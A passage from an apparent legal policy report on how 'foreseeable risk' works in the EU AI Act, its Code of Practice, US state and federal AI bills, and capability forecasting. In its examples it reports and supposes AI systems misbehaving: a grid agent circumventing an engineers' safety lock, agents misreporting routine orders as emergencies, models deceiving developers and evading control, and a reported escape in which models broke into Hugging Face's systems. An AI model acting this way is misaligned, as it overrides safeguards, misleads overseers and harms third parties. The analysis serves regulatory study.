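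### Systemic risk in general-purpose models

Since general-purpose models have no intended purpose, the Act starts from their capabilities and defines a special class of systemic risk, in Article 3(65). Such a risk must meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
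3. It can spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that use the model.

Foreseeability appears only in the second condition, as part of one alternative. A risk could apparently qualify because of the models' reach, even if no one could have foreseen its particular effects. It would still have to involve some prospect of harm to count as a risk.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. "Possible" is broader than "foreseeable", but the duty applies only to systemic risks, so the definition of that term still matters. If a model caused a kind of harm that nobody had described, the provider could argue that the harm's effects were not reasonably foreseeable, so it was never a systemic risk and the provider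 had no duty to assess it. The Commission could reply that hundreds of millions of people used the model and that this reach is enough to make the risk systemic. Both arguments fit the text, and enforcement is too recent for the courts to have settled the matter.

### The code of practice

Article 55 is short, and most of the practical detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025). Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the article's duties into ten commitments. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may comply with the Act in other ways, and a recital in the Digital Omnibus says that following such codes creates no legal presumption of compliance. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, and it is by far the most detailed account of what a careful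 provider should do.

Suppose a developer sells its model to software firms that build purchasing agents for hospitals. Each agent reads the news, monitors stock levels and orders medicines by itself. A rumour spreads that a common antibiotic is running short, and every agent reads the same story and orders three months' supply. The wholesalers run out, and patients at other hospitals go without. How would the Code deal with this risk if it had never happened before?

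#### Finding the risk

The Code's recital (g) recognises the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess. In practice, this means companies should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. If 200 hospitals use the agents today, even a simultaneous rush would cause the wholesalers little trouble. But if that number doubles every six months, 3,200 hospitals will be using them in two years.

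Measure 2.1 then gives two ways for a risk to enter the assessment. Every company must assess four specified risks, which Appendix 1.4 lists:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The antibiotic shortage is none of these. The nearest is loss of control, but the hospitals could switch their agents off at any time.

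The company therefore has to identify the risk through the second, open process. It uses research, information about its own and similar models, and reports of incidents and near misses to list risks of five broad types, including risks to public health. The Code also lists possible sources of risk, such as poor coordination between AI models. A thoughtful employee reading that list might well think of the shortage.

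The company must then decide whether the risk is systemic. It could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, since simple ordering software can also cause panic buying. A critic could answer that only an advanced model can read a news story, draw conclusions and run a hospital's purchasing for weeks without help. If the company accepts its own argument, the process ends for that risk. It cannot dismiss the four specified risks this way, so the fixed list is a useful safeguard even though it is short.

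#### Testing for what nobody expected

If the company accepts that the risk is systemic, it must write scenarios, gather outside information (for example, by interviewing hospital pharmacists) and test the model. Measure 3.2 requires some of the tests to be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's abilities and emergent properties.

The company's testers might put 500 agents in a simulated market and watch what they do. They find the rush they expected, but they also find that some agents describe routine orders as emergencies to get ahead in the queue, which nobody had listed.

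However, the purpose of open-ended testing under Measure 3.2 is to improve understanding of "the systemic risk", meaning one that the company has already identified. If nobody had thought of a shortage, the measure would not have required a simulated market for medicines. Unexpected test results can still add risks to the list, because Measure 2.1 requires companies to use relevant information about the model the next time they identify risks.

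Next the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Under the Code, the estimate could be a description such as "unlikely" with "high" impact rather than a precise number.

#### Tiers, margins and forecasts

Companies normally define tiers of capability under Measure 4.1 to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. In this case the company might measure how long the model can run a hospital's purchasing without human correction, with tiers at 7, 30 and 90 days. It might then require a person to approve every large order if a model is at the 30-day tier.

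The company must also add a safety margin to allow for changes in the model after the assessment, tests that don't reveal everything the model can do, and safeguards that people bypass. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so the company has to justify its own.

Suppose that in the past customers with better tools got the company's models to work 50% longer than its own tests had suggested. A model that manages 20 days in the test could then manage 30 in use, so the company should treat 20 days as the threshold:

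$20 \times 1.5 = 30$

If the new model scores 22 days, it has already crossed the 30-day tier once the margin is included, so the company must introduce the approvals.

A margin like this works well when the danger is known but its size is uncertain. It helps much less with a harm that is missing from the list, because there is no measurement to adjust. Extra safeguards might happen to prevent such a harm too, but the company could not know how much protection they provided.

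Measure 1.1 also requires the company to estimate, for every risk with tiers, when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as a 30% chance within six months and a 70% chance within a year. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and may use forecasts made jointly with other companies.

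Such forecasts can help a court avoid hindsight bias even when they are wrong, because they were made before the outcome. They also make it harder for a company to claim later that no one could have foreseen a capability. That may tempt companies to forecast vaguely, though a range from six months to ten years would be hard to justify to a regulator.

#### Acting early

Under Measure 4.2, companies may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also act if it is reasonably foreseeable that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. Negligence law uses reasonable foreseeability to limit responsibility for past harm, but here it requires companies to act before the risks become unacceptable.

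Suppose the company calculates that the risk of a shortage would become unacceptable at 1,000 hospitals. It has 200 today and the number doubles every six months, so it will pass 1,000 in about 14 months. It could limit the size of orders, restrict its licences or stop accepting new hospitals. But whether it must do so now depends on if 14 months counts as "soon", which the Code does not define.

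Before release, the company must also write a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify why the risks are acceptable, and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The company could list two:

- more than 1,000 hospitals use the agents;
- wholesalers stop having people check unusually large orders.

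If either condition is met, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report. This is one of the Code's better ideas, because officials can count hospitals much more easily than they can argue about what someone should have foreseen. The company must also update the report for reasons it did not list, such as a near miss with a similar model or a new finding that undermines its tests.

Foreseeability can also reduce a company's work. Appendix 2.2 lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one that has been through the process. It can do so if it does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from trivial differences), and there is no other reason to think the new model more dangerous. The company then has lighter duties, including fewer updates and less access for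 outside evaluators. A company that fails to imagine new risks could therefore have less to do, although it must first go through the identification process and leave a wide margin for uncertainty.

### Is the Act precautionary?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Act is precautionary, partly because the precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. The best argument that it is precautionary is that providers must assess and reduce risks before release, even if no one has proved harm. Some of the bans, such as those on social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images, also apply to a whole practice, whether or not a particular company would have hurt anyone.

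Article 9 of the Act starts from known and foreseeable risks, excludes those the provider cannot reasonably reduce, and allows any remaining risk that is acceptable. A strongly precautionary law would probably require a licence for the most capable models. Under the Code, companies instead set and apply their own criteria for acceptable risk. They normally send their report to the AI Office by the day of release, but sometimes up to 15 working days later.

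The Code names the precautionary principle, but in recital (g) this leads only to the fairly modest conclusion that companies should extrapolate trends. The safety margin and the duty to act early are more precautionary in practice. Overall, EU law seems precautionary about when companies must act and who must do the work, but fairly conventional about which risks count.

### What applies now

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late.

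| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
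| 2 December 2027 | Article 9 and related rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

Article 9 therefore binds no one yet. Even after December 2027, a hiring tool that was already on sale by then will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to release tools before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward.

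The rules for general-purpose models are already in use. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the AI Office gained its powers. Some concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself, although *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff.

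In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other organisations' systems during tests. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Hardwareluxx's October report, *Hugging-Face-Hack*, mentions no finding of a breach and no penalty.

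### Models that stay inside the company

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that companies should not put systems on the market if they themselves call them very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company that followed this advice might still use the model internally, and it is unclear whether the Act would then apply.

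This became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model meant only for internal use.

The text of the Act mostly favours the companies. Article 2(1)(a), which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. It also covers "putting into service", which includes a company's own use in the EU, but only for AI systems, not for models. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, concludes that internal research models and tests before release are generally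 outside the Act.

Andrš warns companies not to assume this. Recital 97 of the Act partly supports the warning, saying that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It also describes the research exclusion as covering models whose sole purpose is research, development or prototyping. A model used every day to write code for a company's commercial products also has another purpose. But recitals only help to interpret a law, and a court could not easily use one to override Article 2.

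The Commission has taken a position between these two. An official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading could lead to the first court battles over the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has gone further, saying the rules cover a model's life cycle.

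The official's reading does not fit well with a duty to foresee risks, because a company has to assess the danger of an escape before it happens. If the Act applies only once the model escapes, the company had no duty under the Act to make that assessment, and the Commission could hardly penalise it for not doing so. The Commission could still demand information and corrective measures afterwards.

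The Act might also apply by another route, because its research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather reliable data. A model's accidental escape from a closed test does not really fit that definition.

The Code goes further than the Act's text. Its signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and its definition of "use" includes use by the company itself. The Code also treats different versions of a model as one model, including those with few or no safeguards, so it covers unreleased versions of a model that is already on sale. A completely new research model is harder to cover, because the Code uses the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, including its research exclusion.

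The AI Office does get some information about such work. When a company reports on a model it is about to release, Measure 7.3 requires it to describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ in abilities and behaviour. Officials can therefore learn that a more dangerous model is coming, even if the company has no clear duty to assess that model until it is ready for sale.

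## Foreseeable risk in US state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. Since January 2026 it has applied to the risks of a company developing, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the state summaries of any assessments of their internal use, normally every three months. But the act covers only "catastrophic risk", which must be foreseeable. New York and Illinois have copied this definition almost word for word. Other lawmakers have instead used foreseeability to define a duty to prevent harm.

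### One definition in three states

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, a catastrophic risk must meet five conditions:

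- it is foreseeable;
- it is material;
- the developer's work on the model, or the model's use or release, would "materially contribute" to the harm;
- the harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
- in that incident, the model would do one of a few listed things.

None of the acts defines "foreseeable", and they leave out "reasonably", which the EU AI Act and most negligence cases include. Read literally, the definition would therefore be very broad. A court would probably still ask what a careful developer would have foreseen. If it didn't, the word "material" would have to exclude far-fetched risks.

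The acts don't define "material" either, or give a numerical threshold for it. In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important, and for uncertain events courts consider both how likely the event is and how large it would be. Suppose staff at a large developer estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that their model will contribute to a $2 billion cyberattack. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, which few people would call material for a company that size. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $20 million a year, which is much harder to dismiss.

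A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its only or main cause. If a model helps terrorists with the one step in making a pathogen that they had been unable to complete, the definition still applies even though they also needed a laboratory. Minor help, such as translating a list of supplies, would probably not be enough.

Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would qualify. But the thresholds leave out many serious harms. If a model stole $5,000 from each of 300,000 people, the $1.5 billion total would count only if a court treated all the thefts as a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, however large.

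### The listed routes to harm

The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a power company uses an agent built on a frontier model to run its grid. The power fails during a January storm, and 60 people die of cold. It might have happened in any of these ways:

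1. The agent misread the weather forecast and overloaded a line, while following all its instructions.
2. Criminals used the model to break into the grid's controls, and supervised each step.
3. Engineers had locked a switch for safety, and the agent found a way round the lock because it had a target for cutting costs.

Only the third harm clearly fits the list. The first was an honest mistake, so it was not murder, and manslaughter is not on the list. The second was a cyberattack, but the list's cyberattack category seems to exclude attacks that people supervise. A careful developer could have foreseen all three. For harms like these, the list limits the definition much more than the word "foreseeable" does.

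The third route is also broad enough to cover escapes by methods that nobody has thought of. If courts follow the reasoning in the Edinburgh manhole case, an escape will count as foreseeable when the developer could foresee that a model might evade control, even if it could not foresee how.

The acts then exclude risks from three sources. The first is information that people can already get, in a substantially similar form, from somewhere other than a foundation model. This excludes a textbook explanation of how to grow a bacterium, but perhaps not a working protocol that a model assembled from 50 papers. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

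New York's original bill used a narrower test, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Bolton v Stone* shows the difference, because an injury from a cricket ball hit into the road was foreseeable but very improbable. When New York amended the act, it adopted California's wording but weakened the act in other ways. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

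A list of dangers needs updating as people discover new ones. California's yearly review covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies its act regulates, so nobody has to reconsider the list of harms. New York's regulators must include any recommended changes to that state's act in their annual reports, which start in 2028. A similar rule applies in Illinois from 2029.

### What the word limits in a disclosure law

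SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. Its definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines what the developer must assess and report. The law does not directly require developers to prevent catastrophic harm or to hold back a model that is too dangerous. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required reasonable care.

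Suppose two companies each have a model that scores 65% on a test of laboratory skills. One has promised in its framework to hold back any model that scores above 60%. If it releases the model anyway, it breaks the law, even if nobody is hurt. The other has promised only to consider extra safeguards above 60%, so it complies if it considers them, decides against them and releases the model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the first company and nothing from the second. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although the frameworks are public, so critics can point out weak ones.

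A court might examine foreseeability more closely in a case about false statements. The acts forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives novices no real help with biological weapons, and a month later outside researchers get expert-level help from it with cheap extra training. A judge would have to decide whether the report was reasonable when the company published it. That would probably depend on which tests a careful developer would have run, much as in a negligence case.

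A person injured by a model can still sue for negligence, because all three states' laws leave other legal duties in place. The New York law's term for this is "cumulative."

In a lawsuit, the developer's published assessments would be useful evidence of what its staff had foreseen. The California and New York legislatures also found that safety will partly depend on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. These findings create no duty by themselves, but an injured person's lawyer would certainly quote them. New York's act bars private lawsuits over violations of the act itself.

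### Reporting an event that nobody foresaw

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days of discovery in California and 72 hours in the other two states. In all three, there are four kinds:

| Kind of incident | Must anyone be hurt? | Does it depend on a foreseeable risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
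| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes, above the thresholds | Yes |
| The developer loses control of the model | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
| The model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | No | Yes, because it must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

The definition covers some events that nobody foresaw. If a model escapes by an entirely new method and one person is injured, the developer must report it even if no one could have predicted it. But if the model breaks into another company's computers and injures no one, the developer must report the loss of control only if the model also deceived the developer in a way that showed an increased catastrophic risk.

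A new kind of harm could go unreported if it involves no loss of control. For example, thousands of patients might follow a model's advice to combine two common medicines, and 80 of them might die from an interaction that no doctor knew about. The developer would have no duty under these acts to report the deaths, because nobody stole the weights, the model deceived no one and stayed under control, and the deaths fit none of the listed routes.

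The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would close part of this gap. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four triggers for an incident, including loss of control, require no harm. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

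### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A developer that should have foreseen that its hiring tool would reject older applicants had to take reasonable steps to prevent this, not just disclose it.

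The legislature repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect. Officials had doubted it from the start, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026). Polis signed it with "reservations" and soon joined a statement warning about a patchwork of state rules. Philip Weiser, the attorney general who would have enforced it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025, and the legislature postponed it that month. In March 2026 a working group that Polis had convened proposed removing the duty to mitigate discrimination and narrowing the disclosures.

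The federal government also opposed the act. A White House order of December 2025 criticised it by name and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. By 28 April a magistrate judge had granted a joint motion to pause enforcement, according to HR Dive (2026). The lawsuit may have hastened the repeal, but it cannot have been the original reason, because the working group had proposed dropping the duty three weeks before xAI sued.

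xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) did attack the wording as vague. It describes "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" as "undefined and uncertain". But this takes up one short paragraph of a 75-page document. Most of the vagueness claim concerns other terms, such as "historical discrimination" and "substantial factor", and xAI's main arguments were about free speech, interstate commerce and equal protection. The Justice Department's case rested on equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

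xAI's attack on "reasonably foreseeable" looks weak by itself, because courts have applied the phrase for generations without a statutory definition. xAI argued elsewhere in the complaint that it could be liable no matter how unforeseeable the discrimination was, which is hard to reconcile with a duty limited to known or reasonably foreseeable risks.

xAI had a better point about when a developer has done enough. Its model, Grok, is a general-purpose model that customers use to screen job applicants, process mortgages and draft medical summaries. The company argued that no clear point exists at which rebalancing such a model satisfies the duty of reasonable care. There are few court decisions to guide a developer on this, and each violation could have cost $20,000. If every affected applicant counted as a separate violation, a tool that treated 1,000 people unfairly could have cost its developer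 $20 million. The case produced no ruling on vagueness before the repeal, so other states can still try similar wording.

### Duties of care in federal proposals

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a draft released in March 2026, would impose a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that people could sue over physical injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to their reputation or psychological anguish. These harms go far beyond the state definition of catastrophic risk. One person with a modest financial loss could sue, without having to show that the harm came from a listed type of dangerous conduct.

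The draft would also allow strict liability claims. Foreseeability can still matter in such claims through the definition of a defective product. For example, under the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, someone who claims that an AI system's design was defective would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm.

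Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to stop eating. The family's lawyer might argue that the developer could have added a filter for conversations about extreme dieting. The family would have a good case, because this danger is well known. The case would be much harder to win if the harm came from a kind of conversation no one had thought dangerous, since no designer would have had a reason to build a filter for it.

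Blackburn's text was still a discussion draft in late April 2026, according to Clarksville Online's *Senator Marsha Blackburn Highlights Growing Support for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). The AI LEAD Act has not become law either.

In September 2026 a group of senators discussed another duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that one idea would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) described the proposal as covering "known" risks. If the final wording were that narrow, a developer could ignore a danger that no one had yet demonstrated, even if a simple test would have revealed it. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported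 that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 news emerged that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. Only the commerce department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

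A company spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026). The framework recommends using California's definition of catastrophic risk, "foreseeable and material", for the general rules. The power to stop a model would therefore require a more urgent risk than the duty to assess one.

In practice, "imminent" would probably matter more than "foreseeable", because if the commerce department can show a judge that a disaster is imminent, someone has already foreseen it. But a foreseeable risk may not be imminent. For example, a model might be gradually getting better at evading its developer's controls, and engineers might expect it to become dangerous in about a year. That risk is foreseeable and on the list, but a judge might well decide that it is not imminent. The government would then have to wait, or rely on the bill's other requirements,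 such as testing and independent evaluation.

The list also omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which California's includes. The power to block would apparently not cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas, however clear the evidence. The omission matters more because the bill would override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would not tell reporters how widely it had circulated the draft or how lawmakers had responded, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

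The same word thus has quite different effects in these texts:

| Text | Wording | What foreseeability does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Limits what developers must assess and disclose, and some of the incidents they must report | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same, and so affects what yearly outside audits cover from 2028 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
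| Colorado SB 24-205 | "Known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination | Sets the scope of a duty to take reasonable care | Repealed in May 2026 before taking effect |
| Blackburn's draft | Foreseeable harm | Sets the scope of a duty to prevent harm | Discussion draft as of April 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Foreseeable risks of harm | Helps decide whether a design was defective, and so whether the developer must pay | Introduced in September 2025, not law |
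| Anthropic's draft bill | "Foreseeable, imminent" risk from listed threats | Limits when a judge may suspend a model | Pitched to lawmakers by October 2026 |

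## Predicting what a frontier model will be able to do

Under any of these rules, a court or regulator may have to decide what a careful developer could have known about a model's abilities before releasing it. Before an expensive training run, developers can usually predict some of a model's properties very well, such as how accurately it will predict text. They find it much harder to predict whether the model will be able to break into a bank's computers, which is the kind of fact that matters for liability.

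### Why the average error falls smoothly

In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Engineers measure its errors with the loss:

$L = -\frac{1}{n}(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_n)$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a test text, and each $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so researchers also call it "log-perplexity".

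As developers use more computation and data, the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve towards a floor, because no one can predict text perfectly. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the remaining distance to it. If one model has a loss of 0.90, a model with ten times the computation would have a loss of 0.82, and one with a hundred times would have about 0.76. Engineers can fit such a curve to several small models and predict the loss of a large one before they pay to train it.

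The curve is smooth because the loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a three-digit sum, and a new model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, where the old one gave it 1%. The new model has learned to add, but this lowers its loss by only 0.000045. A model learns thousands of skills at different points in training, and the average of all their small jumps looks like steady progress. Engineers can therefore predict the loss accurately and still have little idea which skills the model will have.

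### The dispute over emergent abilities

Ganguli and colleagues drew attention to this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). One of their examples was three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small models would have had little reason to expect the largest model's score.

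In the same year, Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that no one could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often creates the apparent jump in ability. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored the same kind of output with partial credit, the improvement usually became gradual.

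The arithmetic behind their argument is simple. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and its errors are independent:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a model's success rate on each step of a task rises from 80% to 99%, a researcher who scores only finished tasks sees it go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding.

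Later work on AI agents supports this picture. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fits agents' results on long software tasks about as well as a more complicated one. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured by how long the work would take a person. If $h$ is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

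$0.5^{t/h}$

An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of the two-hour ones. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute. This pattern suggests that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, and that the agents rarely recovered from an early mistake. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because people are better at noticing their mistakes.

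Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about many of the graphs, but their point helps developers less than it seems to. An attacker who gets nine of the ten steps right in an attack on a bank may do its customers no harm. The finished task is therefore the right thing to measure for harm, even if it makes progress look sudden. Developers also can't score a task step by step until someone has thought of it.

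Partial credit gives useful warning of a danger already on the developer's list. If a model gets 80% of the steps in an attack right but completes only 11% of attacks, its developer should expect the next model to complete many more. A developer who records only the 11% might well think there is plenty of time.

### Forecasting with time horizons

The best-known method for forecasting performance on whole tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) paid skilled programmers to do a set of software tasks, timed them, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon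 of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months in between.

How well could someone have used this to predict the models of November 2026, 20 months later? If horizons kept doubling every seven months, the forecast would be

$1 \text{ hour} \times 2^{20/7} \approx 7 \text{ hours}$

With a doubling time of four months, it would be

$1 \text{ hour} \times 2^{20/4} = 32 \text{ hours}$

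In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. A doubling time of just over four months would have produced that figure.

The long-run trend therefore gave a forecast that was about four times too low, and the result was also above the range implied by its stated uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, which implies 6 to 13 hours by November 2026. But they also noticed that progress might have sped up since 2024. Their trend for 2024 models alone had a doubling time of 143 days, which implies about 19 hours. A careful reader had good reason to take this higher forecast seriously, though not to be sure of it.

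The comparison has a serious weakness, because METR used different tasks for the earlier and later measurements. By early 2026 the best models could do most of the original tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks are unreliable. The November figure comes from a new set with much longer tasks. If the new tasks are easier or harder for models than old ones of the same length, the change of test skews the apparent progress from 1 hour to 27.

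A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any job that takes an expert 27 hours. METR's human testers were skilled but new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to do some of METR's own programming jobs as the people who maintained the code. If the same ratio applied to the new tasks, 27 hours for a newcomer would be about 1.5 to 5.4 hours for someone who knew the project.

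A developer also can't tell from the number which tasks the model can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with an average success rate of 50% could therefore complete a dangerous task every time.

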